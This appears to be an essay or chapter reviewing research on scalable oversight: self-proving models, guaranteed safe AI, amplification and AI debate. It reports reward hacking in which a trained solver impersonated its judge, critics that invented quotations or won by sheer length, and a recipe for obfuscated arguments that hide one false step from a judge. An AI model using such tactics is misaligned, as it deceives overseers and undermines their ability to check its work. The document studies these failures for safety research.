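A user who knows that a model is right 99% of the time still can't tell whether a particular answer is wrong. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) therefore train "self-proving" models, which give an answer and then try to convince a fixed verifier that it is right through an interactive proof. People write the verifier by hand and prove that it is sound.

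They tried this on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. A prover can show this by supplying the multipliers −1 and 3, because 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. The verifier checks that sum and checks that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A prover that answered 3 could not supply multipliers that give 3, because every sum of this form is a multiple of 6.

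One training method has the model imitate records of exchanges that the verifier accepted. When no such records exist, another method rewards the model whenever the verifier accepts an exchange. Amit and colleagues tested the first method on a small model, with numbers up to 10,000.

| What the model learned from | Correct answers | Answers it proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | it gave no proofs |
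| Accepted exchanges | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Accepted exchanges with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.7% |

In the last row, about 2% of the answers were correct but unproved, so a user would have to ask again. Training for proofs lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, which seems worthwhile if mistakes have serious consequences.

The verifier's guarantee covers every possible prover, so no amount of training can teach a model to make it regularly accept wrong answers. OpenAI's experiment with school mathematics had no such protection, because its verifier was a trained model. But a fixed verifier requires an exact definition of a right answer. Greatest common divisors are also an easy case, because the verifier could have computed them quickly using Euclid's algorithm.

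### Proofs about the physical world

The specification of a sorting program concerns only its input and output. With a car or a power grid, people care about what happens next, so a proof also needs premises about the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to give AI systems safety guarantees with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
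- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which supplies a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it won't

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. World models range from black-box simulators, through models that human experts have audited, to models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete account of everything people might want, which nobody knows how to write.

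A heating controller is a simple example. The specification is that a room starting at most 10 degrees below 20 °C gets within 1 degree of 20 °C in half an hour. The world model describes how the heater and the outside air change the room's temperature. Suppose it follows that the gap to 20 °C shrinks by at least 10% every minute. The gap is then below 1 degree after 22 minutes, so the controller meets the specification.

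The gap acts as a certificate because the verifier only has to check what happens in a single minute instead of simulating every possible half-hour. Engineers call such a quantity a Lyapunov function. When nobody can find one by hand, a neural network may be able to learn one, as Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* (2026).

If someone leaves a window open, the gap may stop shrinking. The proof is still valid, but one of its premises is false. A valid proof guarantees only that the conclusion is at least as probable as all its premises together. If people are 90% confident in the world model, even a flawless proof justifies only 90% confidence in the result. (The room might warm up anyway, but the proof gives no reason to expect it.)

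Small errors also add up over a long plan. Suppose that the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a plan of n steps that is safe in the model is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.1%, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

Even proofs about software depend on a world model, because they assume that the computer works as its designers describe. Dalrymple and colleagues mention verified systems that attackers broke into by exploiting the physics of the hardware. They want monitors that compare the world with the model while an AI system runs, and a trustworthy backup that takes over when the two don't match. This seems like the right kind of remedy, since further deduction from a model can't reveal that the world no longer matches it.

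### Consequences nobody thought of

A specification can cause trouble even if the world model is perfect, because its authors don't know everything that follows from what they wrote. For example, suppose that a hospital ward has four nurses, and the manager asks an AI system for a weekly rota that meets two rules:

- Two nurses work every night.
- Nobody works more than four nights.

Seven nights require 14 shifts. Any three of the nurses can cover at most 12, so the fourth has to work at least two. The rules therefore imply that nobody can take the week off. The manager didn't write this and may not want it, but any rota proved to meet the rules will have all four nurses working that week. The manager hadn't seen this consequence of the rules, much as the people of Königsberg hadn't seen Euler's result despite knowing their bridges.

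A specification can also allow too much. In Carnap and Bar-Hillel's terms, it rules out some possible outputs, and a proof shows only that the actual output is not one of those. One specification in Ye and colleagues' benchmark requires that a new bank account start with a balance of zero. Taken alone, it would allow a program that also empties every other account.

No sensible programmer would write that program, but an AI system searches for any program that meets the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop tracking what people want once someone optimises for it. A misstated specification can be more harmful than a misstated theorem, which may only mislead its readers, because a controller built to that specification can do physical damage.

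Deduction can help find these problems before anyone uses the output. The ward manager could ask whether the rules allow each nurse a free week, and the AI system could prove that they don't. While building their benchmark, Ye and colleagues let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to meet or that several specifications contradicted one another. These proofs exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could also look for cases in which two candidate specifications disagree.

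But every specification has infinitely many consequences, and someone has to identify the ones people would object to. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can't show that a specification is the right one.

### Can anyone specify open-ended behaviour?

Dalrymple and colleagues describe how hard it would be to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes. People also disagree in borderline cases about whether someone has come to harm.

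Critics think such problems make the most ambitious guarantees unachievable. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. He doubts that, even with such rules, anyone could measure the starting conditions well enough to derive strong guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that one type of proposal would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

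Defending the approach, Martinez Suñe replies to Dickson that it doesn't require a zero failure rate, only one that people can quantify. This is a fair correction, but the number still has to come from a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they may still be wrong.

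They also argue that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because a dangerous system needs only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do. People might also be unable to read the dangerous system's world model.

They suggest proving that the system is safe for every human behaviour in some broad set, so that the verifier doesn't have to predict what people will do. This could work for a car, which can allow for a pedestrian stepping in any direction at any speed a person can reach. It is much harder for a system that talks to people. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, asks how anyone could describe human psychology this way, or specify that an AI system won't exploit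 it. If the set includes every reaction a person might have to a message, hardly any message is provably safe, but if it leaves some out, the proof may miss the reaction that a manipulative system would aim for.

The developers' guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and monitoring the system while it runs checks whether the model is still accurate. Another critic in the same discussion is therefore wrong to say that monitoring would be pointless if the developers really had a guarantee.

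The two sides disagree much less about software, where specifications are easier to write and a world model can be small. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, though he doesn't consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety.

Britain's main programme in this area, Safeguarded AI, has moved in the same direction. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funding body, is spending £59 million on it. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine teams would work on numerical safety guarantees for AI in safety-critical settings. That November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explained that the agency had dropped a plan to develop specialised AI systems because it expected general ones to gain many of the necessary skills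 anyway.

ARIA later cancelled the next round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Their targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices and software for containing AI agents. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to any difficulty with specifications, so the change is only weak evidence for the critics.

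An earlier American programme sets a good precedent for the new focus. Its verified components held up under sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. But people had to do most of the proofs by hand, and the effort grew steeply with the size of the system. Ammann expects AI to change this, which would leave people to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. The current programme, which runs until the end of 2027, is also paying for tools to help people audit them.

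## Amplification and debate as ways to split up a derivation

Proving that an output meets a specification requires a specification, and many questions people ask AI systems have none. A city might ask which of two public transport plans is better. No kernel can check the answer, because it depends on forecasts, costs and how much people mind waiting for a bus. A person has to judge at least some of the steps, but the whole argument may be too long for one person to follow. Amplification and debate are two ways to keep the person's share of the judging small. In amplification, a person and an AI system build an answer from many smaller ones. In debate, two AI systems argue until their disagreement narrows to something small enough for a person to settle.

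### Building an answer from smaller ones

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts with a person who can't answer a hard question but can split it into easier ones, which is called decomposition. To compare the transport plans, she might ask which is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. Copies of an AI model answer these questions, and she combines the answers into a verdict. Combining them requires value judgments, such as how much a shorter journey is worth.

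The person and the copies together should do better than one copy alone, so the model can improve by learning from their joint answers. Training repeats four steps:

1. The person splits up some questions, gets answers from copies of the current model, and combines them.
2. A second model learns to imitate the way she splits and combines, so that she doesn't have to do it for every training question.
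3. This second model and copies of the main model answer many more questions together.
4. The main model learns to give those answers directly.

At first the main model answers at random, so the person can only answer questions that are easy enough to do alone. Once the model has learned those, she can use its answers to tackle slightly harder ones, and so on. If all goes well, the final model approximates what an enormous team of copies of the person would say. But nobody ever writes out the team's reasoning, so the model's user gets an answer without a derivation. Each round of training splits a question only once, and the finished model may reach its answers in a completely different way from the team.

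Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small tasks with exact answers. In one, a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the model has to find where an item ends up after many applications of the rule. The question "where is it after 20 steps?" splits into "where is it after 10?" and "where does that item end up after 10 more?" The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that split up questions, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers.

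A short program split up the questions in these experiments, so the results show that the training works when somebody already knows a good decomposition. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments did not test whether people can split up interesting real-world questions. Accuracy also fell slightly with each extra level, because the model needed several correct answers from the level below to get one right.

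### How mistakes spread through the tree

Suppose that every question splits into four, and that this continues for five levels below the original question. The tree then has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 questions. If each answer has a 1% chance of adding a new mistake, independently of the others, the chance that the whole tree contains no mistake is

0.99¹³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.0000011

or about one in a million. An average tree contains nearly 14 mistakes. To have a 99% chance of avoiding them all, the model could afford only about one mistake in 136,000 answers.

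A tree with 14 mistakes can still have the right answer at the top. It depends on how the answers combine.

| How each answer depends on the four below it | Example | Chance that the top answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer below makes it wrong | the exact total cost of a plan | about one in a million |
| Only one of the four matters | finding an entry by narrowing down where it is | 94% |
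| It is still right if one of the four is wrong | a forecast that several lines of evidence support | 98.9% |

In the middle row, only six answers matter, one at each level, and 0.99⁶ is about 0.94. The last row assumes that errors carry up to an answer only if at least two of the four answers below it are wrong.

The last row also depends heavily on the mistakes being independent. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and if all four misjudge the evidence in the same way, their agreement doesn't protect against the error. The person can try to split a question so that no single answer decides much, but often this isn't possible. Chen and colleagues met the same limit with a single prover, since their protocol works only if the result survives some wrong judgments.

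Christiano and colleagues reply that a decomposition only has to help a little. If ten copies of the model working together do 10% better than one, the model can still learn from them. That is enough for training, but knowing that a particular answer is probably better than the model's previous one does little to help a verifier decide whether it is right.

In 2021 Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried a related method on whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. A model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries until it had covered the book, and people gave feedback on the separate steps. The summaries were sensible, but only about 5% of them were as good as summaries written by people. A reader who sees a novel in pieces probably misses some of the connections between its parts.

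Amplification now matters mainly for the ideas that later methods took from it. The 2026 experiments described below all test debate or something close to it, although *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) still lists amplification among the main proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than their overseers.

### One path down the tree

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) keeps the tree of questions but shows the judge only one path through it. Two AI debaters each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which debater gave the most useful true information, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

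Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose a debater, Alice, claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and her opponent, Bob, picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she splits it | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
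| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 up to 7, then 3 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 up to 11, then 2 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 up to 13, then 1 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge only has to check that 15 is 3 × 5. Alice could have lied about a different part, but a false total always requires at least one false part, and Bob can follow it down the tree. If she had told the truth, Bob would have had no false part to challenge. For all numbers with up to 100 binary digits, the tree has about 10³⁰ numbers at the bottom, but the debate takes only about 100 rounds.

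*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares the two methods and notes that both end at something a person can manage. But debate treats mistakes differently, because the judge follows a path of only six questions in the tree of 1,365, and Bob chooses the path so that it leads to a mistake that matters. This reduces the judge's work by requiring Alice to get much more right, which is hard even if she is honest. If her tree contains 14 accidental mistakes, Bob can beat her with any one that affects the total, even if he has no better answer.

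Debate can help even where a verifier with a single prover would have to redo the work. With the thousand-passage contract, a second AI system rewarded for finding a bad passage can point to one, and the judge can read just that passage. If it points to nothing, the judge may accept the contract without reading any of it, but is then relying on the second system to have searched properly and tried to win.

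Ordinary questions work in a similar way, though less neatly. In another example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice says that the judge's new passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge would have been confident after each statement, but sometimes wrong. Irving and colleagues therefore want the debate to end only when one side believes it can no longer change the judge's mind.

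### What debate can settle in theory

Irving and colleagues compare the judge to a computer that works in polynomial time. Alone it can answer questions in P, and with one argument to check it can settle questions in NP. If an opponent can reply, it can settle questions about whether some argument has no good reply. With more turns, the question takes this form:

there is a statement x₁ such that, for every reply x₂, there is a statement x₃ such that … the judge accepts

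Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of turns in a debate can grow polynomially with the question's length, then for every question in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which the side with the right answer wins when both sides play optimally. A single prover can achieve the same through an interactive proof, but only if the verifier has an exact formula, whereas a person can judge a debate.

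In a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves, for example, hardly anyone can tell whether the first player can win from a given position, because the answer depends on a vast tree of moves and replies. But two perfect players can settle the question by playing the game from that position, and a beginner can count the score to see who won.

The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- Both debaters always find the best statement, however much computing this takes.
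- The judge never makes a mistake.
- Training actually produces debaters that play this way.
- The debaters compete and don't secretly cooperate.

Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect any practical system to solve everything in PSPACE. They are especially unsure about the judge. In one of their examples, the debaters argue about a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and Bob says that the lemma follows from Theorem 14.2. The debaters narrow their disagreement to one small inference, which the judge can perhaps check without knowing what the words in it mean. Alice can't change her complaint later, because she has already said where the first mistake is.

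This might work for a formal enough subject, but people are prone to accept an argument because they already believe its conclusion, and a judge who can check each statement may still lose track of a hundred of them. Irving and colleagues leave these questions to experiment. In their own experiment, the judge was not a person but a program that guesses a digit from six pixels, like the one in Guan and colleagues' experiment. When two debaters chose which pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. That supports the basic idea, but it doesn't test whether debaters can mislead a judge through wording, since these debaters only revealed pixels.

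### Limiting the honest side's work

To defend a true count of primes, Alice needs the right total for every range Bob might pick. For numbers with 100 binary digits, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes on the order of 10¹⁵ steps. The honest debater might therefore lack the computing power to take part, even though the judge's job would be easy.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a form of debate that limits the honest side's work. The debaters disagree about a long computation made of small steps, some of which require human judgment. The honest side can always win with a number of steps that grows only polynomially, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. The debate is "doubly efficient" because the work stays manageable for both the judge and the honest debater.

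Their method also allows for steps that involve chance, such as asking one of several people who might disagree. The 2018 version couldn't do this well. A dishonest debater could choose the chance outcomes so that each looked plausible but the final result was wildly unlikely. Holland and colleagues set out how the newer protocol prevents it:

1. Alice states the probability that the next step comes out "yes", say 0.7.
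2. The two sides each contribute a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.8 and 0.5. The protocol adds them and keeps the part after the decimal point, 0.3. Since 0.3 is below 0.7, the step comes out "yes".
3. If Bob thinks that 0.7 is badly wrong, he stops the debate. The judge then repeats this one step many times and compares the results with Alice's figure.

Neither side can steer the outcome, because the other side's number is random. The judge looks at one step at most. The number of repetitions depends on how much small errors in the probabilities can change the final answer, and it doesn't grow with the length of the computation.

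In the version Holland and colleagues give, settling one dispute about a human judgment still takes roughly 20 million repetitions of that judgment, even in the most favourable case the theorem covers. Constants this large make the proof simpler, and a practical method would presumably use far fewer repetitions, but a method that is "efficient" in this sense can still require a great deal of human judgment. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) examines more closely how much human input a debate needs.

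A more important assumption is that the honest debater can find the false step in a dishonest argument. This assumption fails for obfuscated arguments, where neither debater can find the false step.

### Deduction as a dialogue

Catarina Dutilh Novaes thinks deduction grew out of debates. In *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction*, she describes a proof as a dialogue between two characters, Prover and Skeptic. Prover asks Skeptic to grant some premises and then puts forward further statements, one at a time. Skeptic can ask why a statement follows, or offer a counterexample, which is a situation where everything Skeptic has granted is true but the new statement is false.

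This explains several peculiar features of deduction. Each step has to preserve truth without exception because Skeptic will look for an exception. The steps have to be small because she will ask about any she can't follow. And people can reason from a premise they think is false, such as that all cows are blue, because Skeptic can grant it for the sake of argument.

Prover and Skeptic compete over each step, but together they are trying to find out what follows. Mathematicians eventually learned to play both parts, so someone writing a proof alone tries to answer Skeptic's questions before anyone asks them.

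The dialogue sometimes happens in public. In 2011 the mathematician Edward Nelson announced a proof that ordinary arithmetic is inconsistent. Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk independently found a faulty step, and Nelson withdrew the claim within days. The three didn't need a judge because each could recognise the mistake once someone had pointed it out.

AI debate needs a judge because the person it is meant to help can't find the faulty step alone. The second AI system takes over Skeptic's search for that step, and the person only decides. Skeptic hears the whole argument and can question any part of it, so the finished proof can convince later readers too. A debate's transcript is less convincing because it covers only one path through the argument. A reader who sees Alice win on that path can conclude that the rest of her argument is sound, but only if Bob attacked its weakest point.

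### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Early experiments gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not make judges more accurate about a text they couldn't read in full. Studies in 2023 and 2024 found clear gains when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, but the gains mostly shrank or vanished when the judge could see the whole text. Some of the benefit may have come from judges learning what was in the text.

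*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests the harder case, in which the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer. One model solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argues for its solution. A critic, which is the same model in another role, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. The paper compares this with consultancy, in which the judge hears only the first model's arguments. The score averages the judge's accuracy on right solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

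| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programming | +14.0 points, or +7.3 with simpler instructions |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | programming | no clear change |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programming | no clear change |

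In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge. These judges also worked through problems themselves less often when they had a critic. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

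Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues say. But the test they suggest takes little effort, and anyone planning to use a critic could first measure whether the critic outperforms the judge.

Further rounds of argument made almost no difference. On the pairs where debate helped, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. This is good evidence for asking a second model to criticise an answer, but much weaker evidence for the theory of debate, in which a long exchange is supposed to lead the judge down the tree to a step small enough to check.

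### Training with a critic

A model trained to please a judge may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic prevents this. They trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. They used the correct answers only to measure the results and never showed them to the judge.

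Without a critic, the solver soon learned to cheat by inserting remarks that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's written reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained about as reliable as before and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
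|---|---|
| Judge only | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The two-point gain is small, though it closes 45% of the gap to training on correct answers. It matters more that accuracy doesn't fall as training continues, because developers who have no correct answers can't tell when a model reaches its peak and may train it for too long.

Without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because long criticism easily impressed the judge. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but they leave the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless developers restrict them. They had instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often did so at first, but later it rarely did and instead picked at the wording of problems, because it was rewarded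 for objecting.

They also tried an even weaker judge, which was limited to fewer than fifty words and had no separate reasoning. With this judge, adding a third turn in which the solver answered the critic made the judge more reliable and the solver more accurate. So rebuttals may help more in training with a weak judge than Elasky and colleagues' results suggest. But in these exchanges the critic also invented quotations, and the solver replied in capital letters.

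Debate is meant to spare the judge from redoing the work, but the experiment loses part of that benefit because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether every step was. Even if the critic exposed a bad step, the answer could still have been right by luck, and the judge might have to solve the problem to find out. Kenton and colleagues recognise that this makes checking much harder than settling one disputed step.

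### People and models as judges

Most of these experiments use a weaker model in place of a person. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) compared weaker models with people, using 507 human participants across all its experiments. The questions covered ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the subject, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed.

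| Judge | What the judge read | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | one adviser, who argued for a single answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The debates corrected people's beliefs, but the percentages imply a group of only 92 people, so a final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing between two statements. Scores rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when small groups voted and confident members' votes counted for more. Letting people discuss the debate with one another made no further difference.

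The paper's title slightly overstates the findings about the models. GPT-5.2 improved, and the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be chance. Both already got most of the answers right without a debate, so a debate had more room to lower their accuracy than to raise it. The collapse of the small Gemma model is more worrying, because it was right fairly often before it was given both sides. A developer who replaces human judges with a small model to save money can't assume that results with people carry over.

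### Letting the two sides agree

Debaters are rewarded for persuading, so some researchers would rather have them cooperate. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, collected 620 difficult exam questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In their method, the models look for the point their disagreement depends on, and either may change its answer. A much weaker model then gives the final answer.

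| What the weak judge had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| A debate between fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| The discussion in which models could change their minds | 62.1% |

Cooperation scored almost 13 points higher than debate on average. But always accepting the answer of the better model in each pair would have scored 64.6% without any discussion. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and in one set of tests the judge accepted their joint answer 605 times out of 607. The judge therefore had almost no chance of noticing when they agreed on a wrong answer.

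Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are broadly honest. Letting honest models sort out their differences makes sense, and resembles the way Prover and Skeptic work toward a shared aim. But discussion offers little to a verifier who doesn't trust the provers, because two dishonest models could simply agree. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than discussion, so a judge who can follow an argument evidently gains something from hearing the best case for each side.

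### Correct verdicts and slanted evidence

A debate can reach the right verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. Holland and colleagues imagine a debate about a bridge that is in fact unsafe. The debater arguing that it is unsafe also wants the judge to believe that the owners neglected it. From the many true statements about the bridge, this debater can choose those that hint at poor maintenance. The judge then reaches the correct verdict from accurate statements, but also comes to believe that the owners were neglectful, a claim nobody has argued for or challenged.

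In the protocol with probabilities, a debater can shift each figure slightly in one direction. Each change is too small for the opponent to challenge, but over many rounds, what the judge sees of the debate can reveal or suggest a good deal about the hidden question. Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge a consistent bias across many rounds as well as a single bad figure. This gives the judge more to check and addresses only this kind of bias.

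A kernel doesn't have this problem, because it only accepts or rejects a proof. People who read a debate also form other impressions from it, and they may act on those. For example, city officials who have just learned that a bridge is unsafe will probably also decide whom to blame, and what they read in the debate may influence that decision.

### What debaters can learn from verdicts

The PSPACE theorem assumes debaters who know how the judge will respond to every argument. In practice, they have to learn this from the judge's verdicts, without ever seeing the correct answers. Lechner and colleagues use a very simple example to show that this learning can fail badly.

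A proposer answers the same yes-or-no question in every round, using one of two arguments. If it uses the decisive argument, the judge always gives the correct verdict, and if it uses the other, the judge sides with whatever answer the opponent supports. The proposer doesn't know the right answer or which argument is decisive, so it starts by guessing both. There is a one in four chance that both guesses are wrong.

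If the opponent always agrees with the proposer, the judge accepts the proposer's wrong answer. The proposer wins, so it repeats the mistake in every later round. If the opponent always objects, the proposer loses until it finds both the right answer and the decisive argument, after an average of 1.5 failed attempts.

The usual way of scoring opponents counts how many rounds an opponent loses in the worst case. In the worst case the proposer is always right and has an unanswerable argument, so every opponent loses every round, and an opponent that always agrees scores as well as any other. Lechner and colleagues fix this problem by counting only the rounds that the opponent could have won. But they also construct an example in which debaters who compete under the new score can be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake.

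This shows that competition can fail even when the judge follows the rules perfectly. It doesn't show that cooperation is safer, because Lechner and colleagues' cooperating debaters really want to find the right answer.

Mistakes by the judge make learning much harder. For any number d, Lechner and colleagues describe a problem on which the best learner makes d mistakes if every verdict is correct. If k verdicts are wrong, every learner's mistakes grow in proportion to k × d. So a judge who is wrong in 1% of rounds may leave the debaters wrong in a much larger share of rounds, however long they train. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is shown the answer after each guess, a learner given wrong answers 1% of the time would eventually have an error rate of about 1%.

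## Arguments whose false step nobody can find

Even if the judge never makes a mistake, the honest side can lose a debate because it doesn't know what to object to. When Alice miscounted the primes up to 15, Bob won because he could tell in every round which half of the range she had got wrong. If he had known only that her total was wrong, he would have had to guess. A dishonest debater can deliberately put him in this position by using an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither side can find the false step.

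### The physics debates

The problem came up at OpenAI in 2019, when Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran debates between people who stood in for AI systems. They describe the debates in *Writeup*. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one, the reader has to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same.) Two people who understood the physics debated each question, one honestly and one in defence of a wrong answer. A judge who knew little physics had up to ten minutes to read the debate and choose an answer. Barnes and colleagues aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time, because they wanted honesty to have a clear advantage and not just a statistically detectable one.

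The first debates had few rules and fell well short of this, even with clever judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend to misunderstand it, or steer attention elsewhere. Barnes and colleagues therefore had each debater make an argument of two to four claims in at most 250 characters. The other side objected to one claim, and the next round was only about that objection. The judge decided the debate on its last round. To stop debaters from changing what their words meant, the rules let an opponent question a copy of the debater saved from an earlier round. People can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds answered instead.

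These rules dealt with evasion, but the dishonest side could still win. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They found such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

Their recipe is easiest to see in logic. Suppose F is false and nobody in the debate can tell whether P is true. The dishonest debater claims both P and "if P then F". Together these claims imply F, so at least one of them is false.

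| | "P" | "If P then F" |
|---|---|---|
| P is in fact true | true | false |
| P is in fact false | false | true |

Exactly one is false either way, but nobody can say which. The debater can then defend each claim X by choosing another statement Q that nobody can settle, and claiming both "if Q then X" and "if (if Q then X), then X". When X is true, both of these are true, and when X is false, exactly one of them is. Each round doubles the number of claims, so after ten rounds there are 1,024, of which only one is false. Someone who could settle ten of the unsettled statements, one for each round, could find the false claim without checking the others.

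In a physics debate, the claims have to sound natural. Barnes and Christiano advise choosing claims that are each probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. After enough rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough useful false claims to support the wrong answer easily.

This evidence comes from a small group of skilled people who knew what they were looking for. When a reader asked whether other physics experts could find the errors, Barnes replied that the team hadn't tested this systematically. The debates show that such arguments are possible in ordinary language, but not how often an AI system would find one.

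### One false step in a thousand

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, exactly one of them is false, and nobody can tell which. Each step then looks 99.9% likely to be true. A judge who inspects one step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the false one, and would need to inspect 950 different steps to have a 95% chance.

Now suppose that all 1,000 steps are true. One debater says that the argument is almost certainly fine, but a dishonest opponent insists that there is a fault somewhere. The judge thinks at first that they are equally likely to be right, inspects one step, and finds nothing wrong with it. The probability of a fault falls only from 50% to 49.975%, so the judge has learned practically nothing about who is right.

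Multiplying the probabilities doesn't help either. If the steps were independent, the chance that all 1,000 are true would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. But both debaters know that exactly one step is false, so the chance is zero. The 99.9% figure is correct for each step, but it doesn't capture this link between them.

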